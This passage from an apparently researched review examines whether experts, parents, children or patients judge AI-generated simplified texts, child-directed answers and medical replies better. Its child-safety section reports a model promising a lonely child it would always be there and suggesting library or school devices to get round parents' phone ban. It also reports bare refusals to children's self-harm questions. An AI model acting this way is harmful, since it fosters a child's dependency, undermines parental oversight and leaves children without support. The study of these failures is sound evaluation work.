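The comprehension scores also do not account for information lost in simplification. The automatic version had lost the information needed to answer nine of the 48 questions, and the researchers left those questions out of its results so that the system would not get credit for the answer "Information does not appear in the text". This was reasonable in a study of readability, but someone who needed one of those nine facts would have been worse off with the simplified text.

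### When ratings and comprehension disagree

In *Comparison of Methods for Evaluating Complexity of Simplified Texts*, Alonzo, Dingman and colleagues (2021) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about which measure to use. They analysed results from 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing adults, a population whose reading skills vary widely. Participants read six science articles, each of which human editors had produced at three levels, suitable on average for American school grades 12, 9 and 4. The researchers told participants that all the texts were simplified, so that nobody would rate a text as easier because of its label. They divided participants into two equal groups by their scores on a standard reading test.

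The best measure was agreement with the statement "This text was easy to read." Among the weaker readers, 89% agreed about the simplest versions, 69% about the middle ones and 48% about the originals. It was also the only measure that detected any difference between versions among the stronger readers.

Comprehension questions revealed a difference only for the weaker readers, only between the simplest and hardest versions of an article, and only when the questions were in plain language. One question, for example, was about an animal's "physical composition" in its harder wording and about what was true of the animal in its easier wording. The harder-worded questions revealed no difference in either group, perhaps because some people understood the article but not the question.

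The two studies are easier to reconcile given how much each answer can show about a text's difficulty. In a Rasch model, this information is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of answering correctly. It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as a question becomes very easy or very hard. At the average scores in the German study, it is about 0.25 for the people with intellectual disabilities and 0.07 for the students, so an answer from the intended readers carried nearly four times as much information. For 25 of the 48 questions, all 18 students answered correctly, so those questions gave no evidence about which version was easier for them. The same problem may have affected the stronger deaf readers' answers to questions about an article's main facts.

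Ratings can also distinguish two versions of a text without measuring comprehension, because readers can see that the sentences are short and call the text easy whether or not they understood it. Alonzo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, one with dyslexic readers and one with deaf readers, in which ratings differed between versions but comprehension scores did not. Säuberli and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of people with Down syndrome, who liked the simplified texts but did not understand them significantly better.

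Those readers belonged to the target population, so replacing outsiders with users would not have resolved the conflict. The comprehension tests may have been too insensitive to detect a real benefit, as they were for most comparisons in the deaf study, or the readers may have overestimated how much they understood. Only a test with questions at the right difficulty could distinguish these two explanations.

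### Marking a text down for its grammar

Säuberli and colleagues suspect that the students judged the automatic texts more harshly because they were more sensitive to grammatical errors. Alonzo, Trussell and colleagues (2022) report evidence consistent with this in *Methods for Evaluating the Fluency of Automatically Simplified Texts*. Two highly literate native English speakers rated sentences from the same six science articles for ease and grammar. The table gives their average scores and the school grade that a readability formula assigned to each version based on word and sentence length.

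| Version | School grade by formula | Difficulty (1 = easy, 5 = hard) | Grammar (5 = best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.4 | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Automatic system 1 | 8.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Automatic system 2 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Human simplification | 8.9 | 1.1 | 4.8 |

The two native speakers found the automatic simplifications harder to read than the originals. One simplification described a search for a "small, elusive lizard, elusive and lizards", which would probably be hard for anyone to read. But the raters had almost no trouble with a grade-12 sentence, so the originals scored well even though many of the intended readers would struggle with them.

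The researchers then mixed sentences from the four sources to make versions of each article that were equally complex but differed in how grammatical they were, and showed them to 29 deaf and hard-of-hearing adults. Among the stronger readers, 85% called the most grammatical versions easy to read, and 52% said the same of the least grammatical. Among the weaker readers, the figures were 65% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. The weaker readers did notice the errors, since 45% judged the best versions grammatical and only 22% said so of the worst, but they did not rate the text with more errors as much harder to read.

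Comprehension scores did not change with the grammar in either group, but this does not show that bad grammar is harmless. The groups had 13 and 16 members, and the questions came from the 2021 study, where they did not detect any gap smaller than eight school grades.

Both studies also suggest that fluent readers don't dislike plain language as such. The native speakers rated the human simplifications as easier and more grammatical than the originals, and the students in the German-language study rated the experts' A2 texts as much easier. But these raters were judging ease and grammar, and a rater asked for "overall quality" might still mark down a text for repeating a word or explaining what a philatelist is.

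The automatic systems in these studies are old. Current language models seldom produce sentences as broken as the one about the lizard, so fluent raters now have less reason to mark simplified text down. But they can still overrate text that is grammatical but too hard for its intended readers.

### Passing a text that its readers cannot follow

Li, Arase and Crespi (2025), in *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition*, built a system that simplifies sentences to help English learners acquire vocabulary as well as understand the text. They trained separate versions of a small language model for beginners (level A), intermediate learners (B) and advanced learners (C), rewarding each version for using words and sentences at its level.

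Three linguistics graduate students judged whether each output was simple, fluent and true to the original, and whether it matched the level of an example sentence. They rated 30 outputs for each level. No English learners took part in the human evaluation.

The students judged 100% of the beginner outputs simple, 100% of the intermediate ones and 96% of the advanced ones. Because the scores barely differ between levels, a developer cannot use them to judge whether a beginner could read the text. The scores were high partly because almost any rewrite would seem simple next to the originals, which an AI model had written to be at least as hard as the highest level on the European scale. In one, a remark about a pregnant woman being too tired to walk somewhere became a sentence about "the prospect of ambulation". Older systems that the researchers used for comparison also scored between 80%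 and 100% for simplicity, including one whose outputs kept the original meaning at most 16% of the time.

The question about levels was more informative. The students judged that 83% of the beginner outputs matched the intended level, compared with 63% of the intermediate and 60% of the advanced ones. They had training for the task and could compare each output with a labelled example, so they may well have been right about most sentences. But the system was meant to help people learn English. To test that, researchers would have to give learners the texts and later check which words they remember.

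Expert approval of a simplified text may not mean that its intended readers will understand it better. Alonzo and colleagues cite a study in which expert readers judged simplified texts to be simpler, but the intended readers' comprehension scores showed no significant difference. The experts may have been right about the language, and readers may still have had difficulty for other reasons, such as lacking the background knowledge needed to follow the texts.

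Experts can also overestimate difficulty. Säuberli and colleagues cite research in which 28 people with intellectual disabilities had hardly any trouble with negation and personal pronouns, which writers of simplified German assume are too hard. A writer who repeats a name in every sentence to avoid "she" may make the text longer and duller without making it easier to read.

### Hard words for native and non-native speakers

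Native speakers can overlook that a phrase is difficult because its individual words look easy. *Detecting Multiword Expression Type Helps Lexical Complexity Assessment* (2020) compared which expressions native and non-native readers marked as difficult, and found that phrasal verbs and similar combinations gave non-native readers noticeably more trouble. A native speaker might simplify "tolerate" to "put up with", but a learner may know those three short, common words without knowing what they mean together.

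*A Report on the Complex Word Identification Shared Task 2018* (Yimam, Biemann and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition to predict which words are hard for non-native speakers. For the English data, 134 native and 49 non-native speakers on Mechanical Turk highlighted difficult words and phrases in short passages, with at least ten people from each group working on every passage. Agreement was at least 83% within each group but only 70% between them.

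The difference may be smaller than these figures suggest. The within-group figure appears to count a phrase as agreed once any two people in the group marked it, which happens easily in a group of ten or more. The organisers also paid a bonus to workers whose choices matched at least half of the others' annotations, which rewarded guessing what other people would mark.

Everyone was instructed to assume a target reader, such as a child, a language learner or someone with a reading impairment. Even the non-native speakers were therefore judging difficulty for someone else to some extent, and two workers might have had quite different readers in mind. *Word Complexity is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2021) notes that second-language learners may find a word hard because it is rare, while length or certain combinations of letters may matter more to other readers. "Ewe" is short but rare, and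 "understanding" is long but common, so which word is harder depends on the reader.

*A Dataset of Word-Complexity Judgements from Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Adults* (Alonzo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compared two groups who might both use simplified text. Eleven deaf and hard-of-hearing adults rated 15,000 English words that 11 second-language speakers had already rated on the same six-point scale. Of the nine word properties tested, such as length, number of syllables and frequency in film subtitles, seven affected the two groups' ratings differently.

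With 15,000 words, however, even tiny differences are statistically significant, and the analysis does not show how large these differences were. All the deaf and hard-of-hearing raters also worked at one university. The result is therefore better evidence that these 22 people differed than that deaf readers and language learners differ in general.

Language learners also differ in which words they find easy. Japanese has borrowed much of its vocabulary from Chinese, and *Difficult for Whom?* (2024) found that the words native Chinese speakers considered easier than other learners did were almost all of Chinese origin. In *Japanese Lexical Complexity for Non-Native Readers* (2023), learners who spoke neither Chinese nor Korean rated words of Chinese origin harder than native Japanese words, with average difficulty scores of 0.062 and 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Chinese and Korean speakers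 in that study also reported better Japanese, which may explain some of the difference between the groups, but general ability would not explain why Chinese speakers' advantage in the 2024 study was concentrated in words of Chinese origin.

A developer who tests simplified Japanese on learners from Beijing could therefore approve a text that learners from São Paulo cannot read. The Beijing learners are also non-native speakers, but they are outside the target population if the product is for Brazilians.

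Studies of single words do not show which of two chatbot answers native and non-native speakers would prefer. A learner might accept a few unfamiliar words to get a fuller answer, or might prefer more of them in order to learn. To find out, researchers would need to show both groups the same pairs of answers and record the learners' language level and first language.

### Naming the readers

Gooding concludes from differences like these that a paper claiming to help a particular group should test its system with that group. The introductions to these papers tend to list several groups together, as if one kind of simplification suited them all.

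The citations behind such lists sometimes provide weaker evidence than they appear to. Two papers that researchers cite as evidence that simplification helps people with aphasia (a loss of language, often after a stroke) only proposed a system and a plan to evaluate it. Another paper, cited as evidence that simplification helps children, found that it could not make the texts easy enough for them.

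Gooding argues that researchers who don't want to test with a specific group can still be honest by presenting their work as general-purpose simplification, without using disabled people to justify it. If they use human raters, they should still report who the raters were, so that others can judge which readers the results might apply to.

This would keep developers of assistive software from taking a paper's opening paragraph as proof that the system works for people with aphasia. Researchers could still develop better algorithms without recruiting disabled readers for every small technical improvement, which answers the objection that doing so is impractical.

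Some papers still treat automatic scores as evidence that a text suits its intended readers. *SimplifyMyText* (2025) presents a system that produces text for several user groups and evaluates it with automatic scores, including a readability formula based on word and sentence length. It concludes from the formula that the text "is accessible to all user groups". But a text gets the same score from the formula whoever reads it, so the score cannot show that the text suits each group.

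Gooding also questions whether a system should decide for the reader what to simplify. If it silently replaces every unfamiliar word, the reader has no say and never sees words they might have wanted to learn. A system that simplifies only what the reader selects avoids both problems, and no outsider has to guess which words are hard. But it also collects a record of what each person struggles to read, which Gooding regards as highly sensitive.

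Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, come closer to what Gooding recommends. They showed people with intellectual disabilities pairs of simplified German texts, recorded which one each person preferred, and used those choices to train language models. The labels therefore come from the system's stated target group. But Säuberli and colleagues found that difficulty ratings were the least reliable measure for people with intellectual disabilities. Choosing between two texts may be easier than rating one on a scale, but readers may prefer a text without understanding it. Comprehension questions about both texts would help to show whether they understood the one they chose.

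## How well do adults judge AI output made for children?

Adults who rate output made for children once belonged to the target population, an advantage that most sighted raters of image descriptions lack, but few remember which sentences were too hard for them at seven. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, give the example of a child who asks a chatbot how babies are made. Most adults would notice if the answer contained too much sexual detail, but they might miss the point at which a gentler answer became too hard for the child to follow.

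### Who labels child-safety benchmarks

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tested how language models respond to 500 risky prompts. In some, the user is a child, for example one becoming dependent on a chatbot. In the others, someone wants the model's help to exploit a child. AI models generated the prompts, and a clinical psychologist and a child-safety practitioner reviewed those in their own fields. The psychologist also labelled the answers about mental illness, emotional dependency and the use of AI as a therapist. A panel of 30 parents labelled most of the rest as acceptable or unacceptable.

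Parents often disagreed with each other. When a second parent relabelled the answers to 30 prompts, the new labels matched the original ones 78% of the time. About 54% would have matched by chance, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.525. When two parents separately compared the same pair of answers, they picked opposite winners in 17.5% of cases. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues then tuned a panel of three AI judges to reproduce the human labels, and it agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 carries 70% of the panel's weight. If it scores an answer 2 on the five-point risk scale, the answer fails even if the other two judges give it the safest score.

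Arif and colleagues wrote 500 questions for ages 7 to 11, based on what parents, teachers and childcare workers described online. An AI judge scored the answers for safety, suitability for the age group, emotional support and other qualities. A child psychologist and a second reviewer with training in psychology approved the scoring criteria, but the researchers did not calibrate the judge's scores against experts' scores.

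They also asked people to choose the better of two answers for a child. Among them were three raters from each of four countries, who judged how well the answers suited children in that country. The Nigerian raters agreed on 33% of comparisons, when about 28% would be expected by chance given how often each rater chose each option. The Chinese raters agreed on 62%.

For *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025), annotators trained in developmental risk labelled answers to 200 prompts, half for ages 7 to 12 and half for ages 13 to 17. None of these three benchmarks describes children among its raters. That is easy to defend, since researchers should not ask a nine-year-old to rate a script for grooming children.

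Adults disagree about what makes a good answer to a child, even when the answer is as simple as "I can't help with that." Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a system that gave a one-sentence refusal to every prompt, and their judges accepted 99.9% of its answers. Jiao and colleagues give such a refusal the second-best of six grades, because it offers the child no explanation or support. Arif and colleagues count refusal without guidance as a failure, and found it in 84% of answers to self-harm questions that gave no sign a child was asking.

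Krishna-Kumar and colleagues do not measure excessive refusal, which they deliberately leave to other tests. The lowest failure rate in their study, 2.3% for Claude Fable 5, therefore shows that the model seldom gave an unsafe answer, but not that a child would have found its answers helpful.

In some evaluations, an AI model also plays the child. Arif and colleagues used one to ask follow-up questions, and human annotators found 70% of a sample of 100 clearly childlike. KORA's *We evaluated the AI apps kids use* tests consumer apps by having an AI model play a child and an AI judge score the conversation. KORA acknowledges that its simulated child may not talk like real children. Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* presents 2,312 prompts in 23 languages and checks its AI scoring with five AI judges. The judges agreed fairly well, with a kappa of up to 0.71, but they could all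 misjudge what a four-year-old understands.

Common Sense Media's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* describes a method in which staff and child-safety experts hold the test conversations themselves, through accounts set to a child's age. Real children had a larger part in *MinorBench*, whose risk categories come from the way students used and misused a chatbot at a middle school. Their behaviour shaped what the benchmark tests, which is different from asking them to judge the answers.

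### What children and parents look for

In *If anybody finds out you are in BIG TROUBLE*, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) asked children themselves to judge chatbots. The 37 fifth-graders, aged 9 and 10 and all from one American school, tried six chatbots that the researchers had built for homework, cooking, songwriting and other activities. In a later session they devised their own criteria, used the chatbots again and rated each one Best, Average or Worst.

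The children's criteria had five common themes: accuracy, speed, clarity, creativity, and social and emotional engagement. One child found a six-paragraph response hard to understand, and another called the long paragraphs "very intimidating". Several wanted step-by-step explanations. A boy stuck on 457 ÷ 9 asked for a refresher on long division, because just getting the answer "would be cheating".

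The children disagreed with each other, so an adult who predicted a single "child's view" of these chatbots would have been wrong about at least one of them. When two children rated the creativity of the same output, one gave it the top rating and the other found it bland and lacking in cultural references. One child thought the AI was almost like a real friendly person, while another called it emotionless.

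Parents had a different list in *SET-PAiREd* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Twenty parents of children aged 3 to 5 reviewed questions that an AI model had written to accompany picture books, which a small robot could then ask the child. They looked at three things:

- **Difficulty.** Eleven parents wanted questions that would stretch the child, and seven worried about questions that were too advanced. Eight avoided very easy questions, except as a way to build confidence.
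- **Variety.** Eleven disliked repetition and wanted a wider range of concepts.
- **Quality.** Nine checked whether questions were clear and coherent, six looked at the wording and five at whether the child could see the answer in the picture.

Only two of the 20 parents mentioned the amount of information a child had to take in, though one of them complained, as the fifth-graders had, that a passage was "just too long". This doesn't show that parents overlook length, because the children and parents were in separate studies and judged different outputs. The fifth-graders read a chatbot's answers for themselves, while the parents edited short quiz questions for children about half that age. Even the children's interest in speed may reflect the task rather than their age, since speed matters to someone waiting for a reply and hardly at all to someone preparing a reading session.

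### Children and adults judging the same output

All ten parents interviewed for *StoryBuddy* (2022), a storytelling chatbot, were confident that they knew what was appropriate for their child. Ho and colleagues have some evidence that parents can be wrong. They asked parents to rate their child's abilities before and after a reading session, and the ratings changed significantly for the two most advanced levels of maths and for awareness of the sounds in words. Parents had tended to underestimate what their children could do.

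A parent who underestimates a child might reject a question that the child could have answered. But the evidence is limited because the researchers compared parents' earlier opinions with their later ones, not with an independent test. Each question had only four options, so a few lucky guesses could impress a parent. Most of the families were also well off, and 17 of the 20 mothers had at least a master's degree.

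AI models may make the opposite mistake. *Children's English Reading Story Generation via Supervised Fine-Tuning of Compact LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that AI-generated stories often use language too complex for young children. Parents who simplify such stories may be fixing a real problem, even if some simplify too much.

The closest thing to a paired comparison of adults and children is a study by Qiao Jin and Irene Ye Yuan, described in NC State University's *How Parents and Kids Really Feel About AI-Generated Images in Children's Books* (2025). In 13 families with children aged 4 to 8, parents and children read stories together, with illustrations made by AI, by people, or by people with AI's help. The children were more likely than their parents to notice when the emotion in a picture did not match the text. Parents worried particularly about mistakes that might encourage unsafe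 behaviour.

This suggests that a panel of parents could approve a picture in which a happy scene looks angry. But the study was small and qualitative, and its data can't be used to calculate how often parents and children agreed, because the children rated how much they liked the stories and pictures while the parents gave long interviews.

Adults can also notice emotional mistakes when they look for them. In *AI-Assisted Social Story Intervention for Special Education* (2026), expert reviewers checked the images for 21 stories made for autistic children. One reviewer pointed out that background characters who were supposed to be chatting among themselves seemed to be laughing at the child in the story. An autistic child who reads the story to prepare for a social situation could learn to expect mockery.

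Evidence on synthetic voices covers teenagers but not young children. In *Identifying synthetic voices qualities for conversational agents* (2022), people of different ages rated the attractiveness of four voices on a scale where a lower score is better. Adolescents' ratings averaged 27.9, close to 28.6 for young adults and 28.7 for middle-aged people. Seniors liked the voices much more, with an average of 20.8. These averages combine all four voices. The age groups differed significantly in how they rated the voices relative to each other, so teenagers and adults may prefer different voices despite their similar averages.

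Ratings of short recordings could also miss things that matter to a child in conversation. *Robot speech* explains that children use the timing of replies and pauses to infer whether a robot has understood them, and that mismatched accents can disrupt their interaction with it. An adult who hears one sentence through headphones could not judge the timing of a reply.

There are too few paired ratings from young children and adults to estimate the gap between their judgments. A study measuring it would also need enough children of each age to distinguish four-year-olds' views from eight-year-olds'.

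### Getting useful ratings from children

Using children as raters instead of adults would create other problems. Young children tend to choose the top of a scale for almost anything they enjoy. Suppose 20 children rate two stories from 1 to 5, and 17 of them give both stories a 5. Only three children have expressed a preference, and even if all three prefer the same story, that would happen by chance one time in four.

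If the researcher instead asks all 20 children which of the two stories they would like to hear again, every child has to choose. A split of 15 to 5 or wider would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. With more than two stories, children can put picture cards in order from best to worst. However, a ranking can't show that a child disliked every story, because one still has to come first.

Children may also want to please the adult who is asking. A five-year-old is unlikely to tell a researcher she has just met that her robot was boring. The researcher can get a more honest answer by saying that somebody else made the robot, or by letting the child answer privately by dropping a token into a box. Group sessions add pressure from classmates, which is why the teacher in the fifth-grade study guided discussions so that no child dominated them.

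Instead of asking, researchers can watch what children do, such as whether they return to a story or wander off. The robot in Ho and colleagues' study has one button that repeats a passage and another that moves on, so a log of button presses would show which passages a child replayed. A child might press "repeat" out of delight or because the question made no sense, so researchers would still have to interpret the log. Attention is ambiguous too. One mother found her child so captivated by the robot that she had trouble taking part in the activity herself.

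Enjoyment also doesn't show that a child has learned anything. Children who used *Colin* (2024), an AI system that makes up stories with them, generally rated it highly for enjoyment. The researchers separately asked them to retell a story and to invent a new one with the same message, and three of the youngest, aged 5 and 6, could not invent one. The enjoyment scores alone would not have shown a developer that these children needed more help.

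Older children can judge more than whether something was fun. The fifth-graders gave a variety of ratings, explained their reasons and distinguished help with homework from cheating. They had tried the chatbots twice and chosen the criteria themselves, which probably made their ratings more considered than quick smiley-face ratings would have been. Still, Dangol and colleagues note that the children's criteria did not emphasise keeping control over the AI, even though they had said they feared depending on it too much.

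### Judgments that adults should keep

Adults should decide whether output is safe, because a child may like an answer for the same reason that it is harmful. In one of Krishna-Kumar and colleagues' test prompts, a lonely child says their parents took away their phone after finding out about the child's AI friend, and asks the model to stay. Kimi K2 Thinking promised to always be there and suggested reaching it from a library computer or a school tablet. A real child in that position might well have given this answer the top score, but the AI judges rated it 4.7 out of 5 for risk.

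Adults should usually check facts too, since a child who asks a question seldom knows the answer. Sometimes, though, children know something the adults don't. Chheda-Kothary, Wobbrock and Froehlich (2024), in *Engaging with Children's Artwork in Mixed Visual-Ability Families*, showed blind and low-vision adults AI descriptions of drawings by children in their families. Most of the adults valued the descriptions despite some mistakes, but the children wanted to correct them. The children were outsiders because the descriptions were for the adults, but only the children knew what they had meant to draw.

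Once adults have removed unsafe and false answers, children can choose among the rest. They are a better source than adults on whether an answer is confusing, dull or so long that a child would give up on it.

However, parents are not always the right adults to judge safety. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or another relative might be harming the child. About a quarter told the child to go to a parent or family member without ruling out the person who might be responsible, and only 31% explicitly named an adult who was not implicated. A parent on a rating panel could easily approve "Talk to your mum or dad" out of habit, because it is good advice for most children. A child-protection worker would be more likely to ask who was causing the harm.

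## How do experts and laypeople misjudge output made for each other?

Experts and laypeople miss different things when they judge output written for each other. A doctor who reads a chatbot's answer to a patient can tell whether the dose is right, but she may not notice which words the patient would have to look up. A layperson can judge how smoothly a contract drafted for lawyers reads, but can't tell whether a court would enforce it.

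### Clinicians rating answers for patients

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) took 195 questions that verified doctors had answered as volunteers on a Reddit forum, and put them to ChatGPT in December 2022. Three health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing which was ChatGPT's. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot's answers higher for quality (4.13 against 3.26) and empathy (3.65 against 2.15).

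One person who had hit their head on a metal bar while running asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list but began with sympathetic advice about caution. The three raters scored the physician's information slightly higher, at 4.67 against 4.33, but they all chose the chatbot's answer, which scored twice as high for empathy. They were partly guessing how each reply would feel to a worried person. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that patients might judge empathy differently and that the raters were also coauthors.

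Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, reused 65 of the questions with 1,454 American adults from online platforms. Each adult read one question and one reply, and imagined having asked the question. Like the clinicians, they rated the chatbot as more empathetic, but by 0.65 points (3.25 against 2.60) instead of 1.50. The study design may explain part of the difference, since the clinicians saw both replies side by side, which sharpens a contrast.

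Ruben and colleagues also labelled the replies as written by a physician or a chatbot, sometimes falsely. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.65 for empathy when participants believed a physician had written them and 3.30 when they knew a chatbot had. Correctly labelled physicians' replies averaged 2.58. The chatbot therefore led by 1.07 points when both replies were labelled as a physician's and by 0.72 when both were labelled correctly. These averages do not quite match the study's overall ones, so they are only a rough guide. Clinicians who rate unlabelled text cannot detect how much empathy ratings drop when readers know a chatbot wrote it. Ruben and colleagues think patients ought to know when a chatbot helped to write to them.

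In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared AI and clinicians' replies to 59 messages that patients had sent to their own clinicians. Thirty laypeople rated their satisfaction with the AI's replies at 3.96 out of 5 and with the clinicians' replies at 3.05. The laypeople were most satisfied with the AI's replies in cardiology, whereas six clinicians rated the AI's information quality and empathy highest in endocrinology. Kim and colleagues conclude that clinicians' scores do not necessarily match lay satisfaction.

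The difference between specialties is weak evidence for that conclusion. Lay satisfaction averaged 4.09 for cardiology and 4.00 for endocrinology, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.19. The gap of 0.09 is less than half its standard error of about 0.24, so the laypeople may not have preferred either specialty. The two groups also answered different questions, and none of the laypeople had sent the messages.

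The study also left out a comparison that would have been more useful to a developer. Kim and colleagues generated several sets of AI replies but showed laypeople only the set that clinicians had scored highest, so they could not tell whether laypeople would have preferred another set.

### Doctors and patients on the same scale

In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024), Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues took 100 questions from a German medical website, each with one answer from the site's doctors and one from ChatGPT. Sixty-four patients and 15 specialist doctors rated how empathetic each answer was and whether it would have helped.

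The specialists gave ChatGPT an average of 4.49 for empathy and the website's doctors 3.07, while the patients gave them 4.18 and 2.70. The specialists scored both higher, but ChatGPT's lead was almost the same in the two groups, at 1.42 points among specialists and 1.48 among patients. A developer choosing between the two sources could have relied on either group's ratings. But a developer who required an average of 4.3 before releasing the chatbot would have released it based on the specialists' ratings and held it back based on the patients'.

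Other studies also find that experts and patients agree. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies, some with clinicians as raters and some with patients. AI text scored significantly higher for empathy than physicians' text in five of six direct comparisons. In *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, 2026), 224 members of the public mostly favoured ChatGPT's answer to a question over a physiotherapist's, as did three other physiotherapists. The 83 members of the public with a degree in a health field did not differ significantly from the rest.

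In most of these comparisons, the chatbot's answers were much longer than the clinicians'. ChatGPT's answer in the physiotherapy study had about 290 words and the physiotherapist's had 55. The chatbot's answers were about four times as long as the physicians' in the Reddit study and nearly six times as long in Kim's. When Ayers and colleagues counted only the longest quarter of physicians' answers, the clinicians' preference for the chatbot fell from 78.6% to 62.0%. Because the answers were so unequal, the agreement between experts and patients does not show that doctors could choose between two full answers on patients' behalf. The same limit applies to the video descriptions, where one set was far better than the other.

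*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses* (Vedder, Blank et al., 2025) hints that experts may sometimes see less difference between answers than patients do. The study collected 200 questions about weight-loss surgery and compared GPT-4o's answers with those of two specialists. Of 189 patients, 64.9% preferred the AI's answers and 18.5% preferred the specialists'. A third specialist, who did not know the source of the answers, also scored the AI's higher for overall quality on easy and medium questions, but there was no significant difference on hard ones. Patients still rated the AI's answers to the hard questions as more complete, at 4.6 against 3.6. Only 13 questions were hard, though, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected in one specialist's scores.

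A small rheumatology study found a clearer split. According to Ruben and colleagues' summary, 17 patients rated a chatbot's answers about the same as physicians' for comprehensiveness, readability and overall preference, while four rheumatologists rated the chatbot lower on all three. The rheumatologists also found the chatbot less accurate, according to a news report on the study, *Can ChatGPT-4 answer patients’ questions about rheumatology?*

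The patients can judge whether they can read the text better than the rheumatologists can, though the rheumatologists are better judges of accuracy. A specialist who disagrees with an answer may mark it down on every scale, including readability. Experts can also disagree with each other about clarity. In *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, experts rated 79% of a model's answers as clear, but the reliability of those ratings was −0.18, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that one expert's score can't be used to predict another's. Reliability also drops when nearly every answer gets similar marks, which may have happened here.

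### Predicting what will help a family

Most of these studies asked clinicians for their own opinion of an answer, but *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) asked them to predict what families would think. GPT-4o mini summarised the notes of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit, and two of eight cardiologists and two of ten parents of heart patients read each summary. On a four-point scale, the cardiologists gave an average of 2.97 when asked how helpful the summary would be for a patient's family. The parents' averages ranged from 3.25 to 3.36.

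That range covers three questions, all worded differently from the cardiologists'. The parents rated how far the summary helped them understand changes in the child's condition or treatment, how helpful it would be during their own child's stay, and how helpful it would be in addition to what the medical team already told them. The last question got the highest score, and it is also the easiest to rate highly, because a summary can be a welcome extra without being good enough by itself.

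No parent in the study read a summary about their own child. Parents can calmly appreciate a clear summary saying that a stranger's child needs another operation, but the same news about their own child might frighten them or make them want detail that the summary omits. Their ratings could be higher or lower as a result, so the study cannot show whether the cardiologists underestimated how real families would rate the summaries.

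The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated every rating as independent. Each parent rated about ten summaries, so one parent who habitually gave a 4 where others gave a 3 would raise the group's average by 0.1. Some volunteers came from a parents' advocacy group, and the parents were more comfortable with language models than the cardiologists were.

The cardiologists may also have had good reasons for their lower scores. They rated the summaries at 3.04 for completeness and 2.96 for needing no revision, so they had noticed omissions and mistakes that a parent would have missed. If they marked a summary as less helpful because it left out a change of medication, they judged the family's interests correctly, even if the family found the summary more helpful than they did.

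Han and colleagues had asked for the summaries to be at a sixth- to eighth-grade reading level, but a standard formula put them at grade 10.6. The parents still rated their readability at 3.36 out of 4. *Assessing ChatGPT’s Educational Potential in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* (Richlitzki, Mansoorian and colleagues, 2025) found a wider gap of the same kind. Thirty patients rated the clarity of ChatGPT's answers about radiotherapy at 4.4 out of 5, although two formulas placed most of the answers at university or upper-secondary level.

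Those patients had just finished radiotherapy and had heard words like "fraction" for weeks, so an explanation of the process could hardly confuse them. The same text might confuse a newly diagnosed patient, who needs the explanation most. The parents in Han's study also had experience of heart disease. Patients who know their illness well can fall outside the intended audience of a leaflet for beginners, much as doctors do.

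A comprehension test would avoid relying on anyone's impression of clarity. Richter and colleagues describe one study that tested patients' comprehension after they had read their pathology reports. Scores rose from 5.23 to 7.98 out of 10 when GPT-4 had simplified the reports, and the time needed to explain a report fell from 35 minutes to 10.

### Errors that patients do not see

In Armbruster's study, three specialists judged each of ChatGPT's 100 answers, and 16 answers were flagged as potentially harmful by at least one specialist. The specialists rated those answers 3.93 for usefulness and the rest 4.59. Patients rated the flagged answers as highly as the others. Armbruster and colleagues call this alarming. They give the example of an answer about gallstones, where a reader could spot the problem only by knowing that stones larger than 3 cm carry a higher risk of cancer.

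Specialists often missed these dangers too. In 15 of the 16 cases, only one of the three flagged the answer. If that specialist scored the answer two points lower and the others scored it as usual, the average would fall by 0.67, about the drop the study found. So a typical specialist may have been almost as unconcerned about these answers as the patients were. Some flags may also have been overcautious, since several were about too much treatment or too little explanation.

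Patients still cannot detect errors that depend on knowledge they lack, no matter how many patients a developer asks. For this reason, Richter and colleagues conclude that AI replies to patients need a clinician's oversight. Outside medicine, autistic workers have valued a chatbot's workplace advice that a job coach thought was poor. Whose judgment should prevail in such a case is a separate question.

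### Laypeople rating work for professionals

Professional translators who correct machine drafts need drafts whose mistakes are few and easy to fix, but crowdworkers have often judged those drafts instead. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a 2017 comparison across 11 languages in which crowdworkers rated machine translations higher for fluency and accuracy than professional translators did. The crowdworkers also made very few changes when they could correct the drafts. One explanation is that people without training in translation miss subtle faults and accept drafts they find hard to improve.

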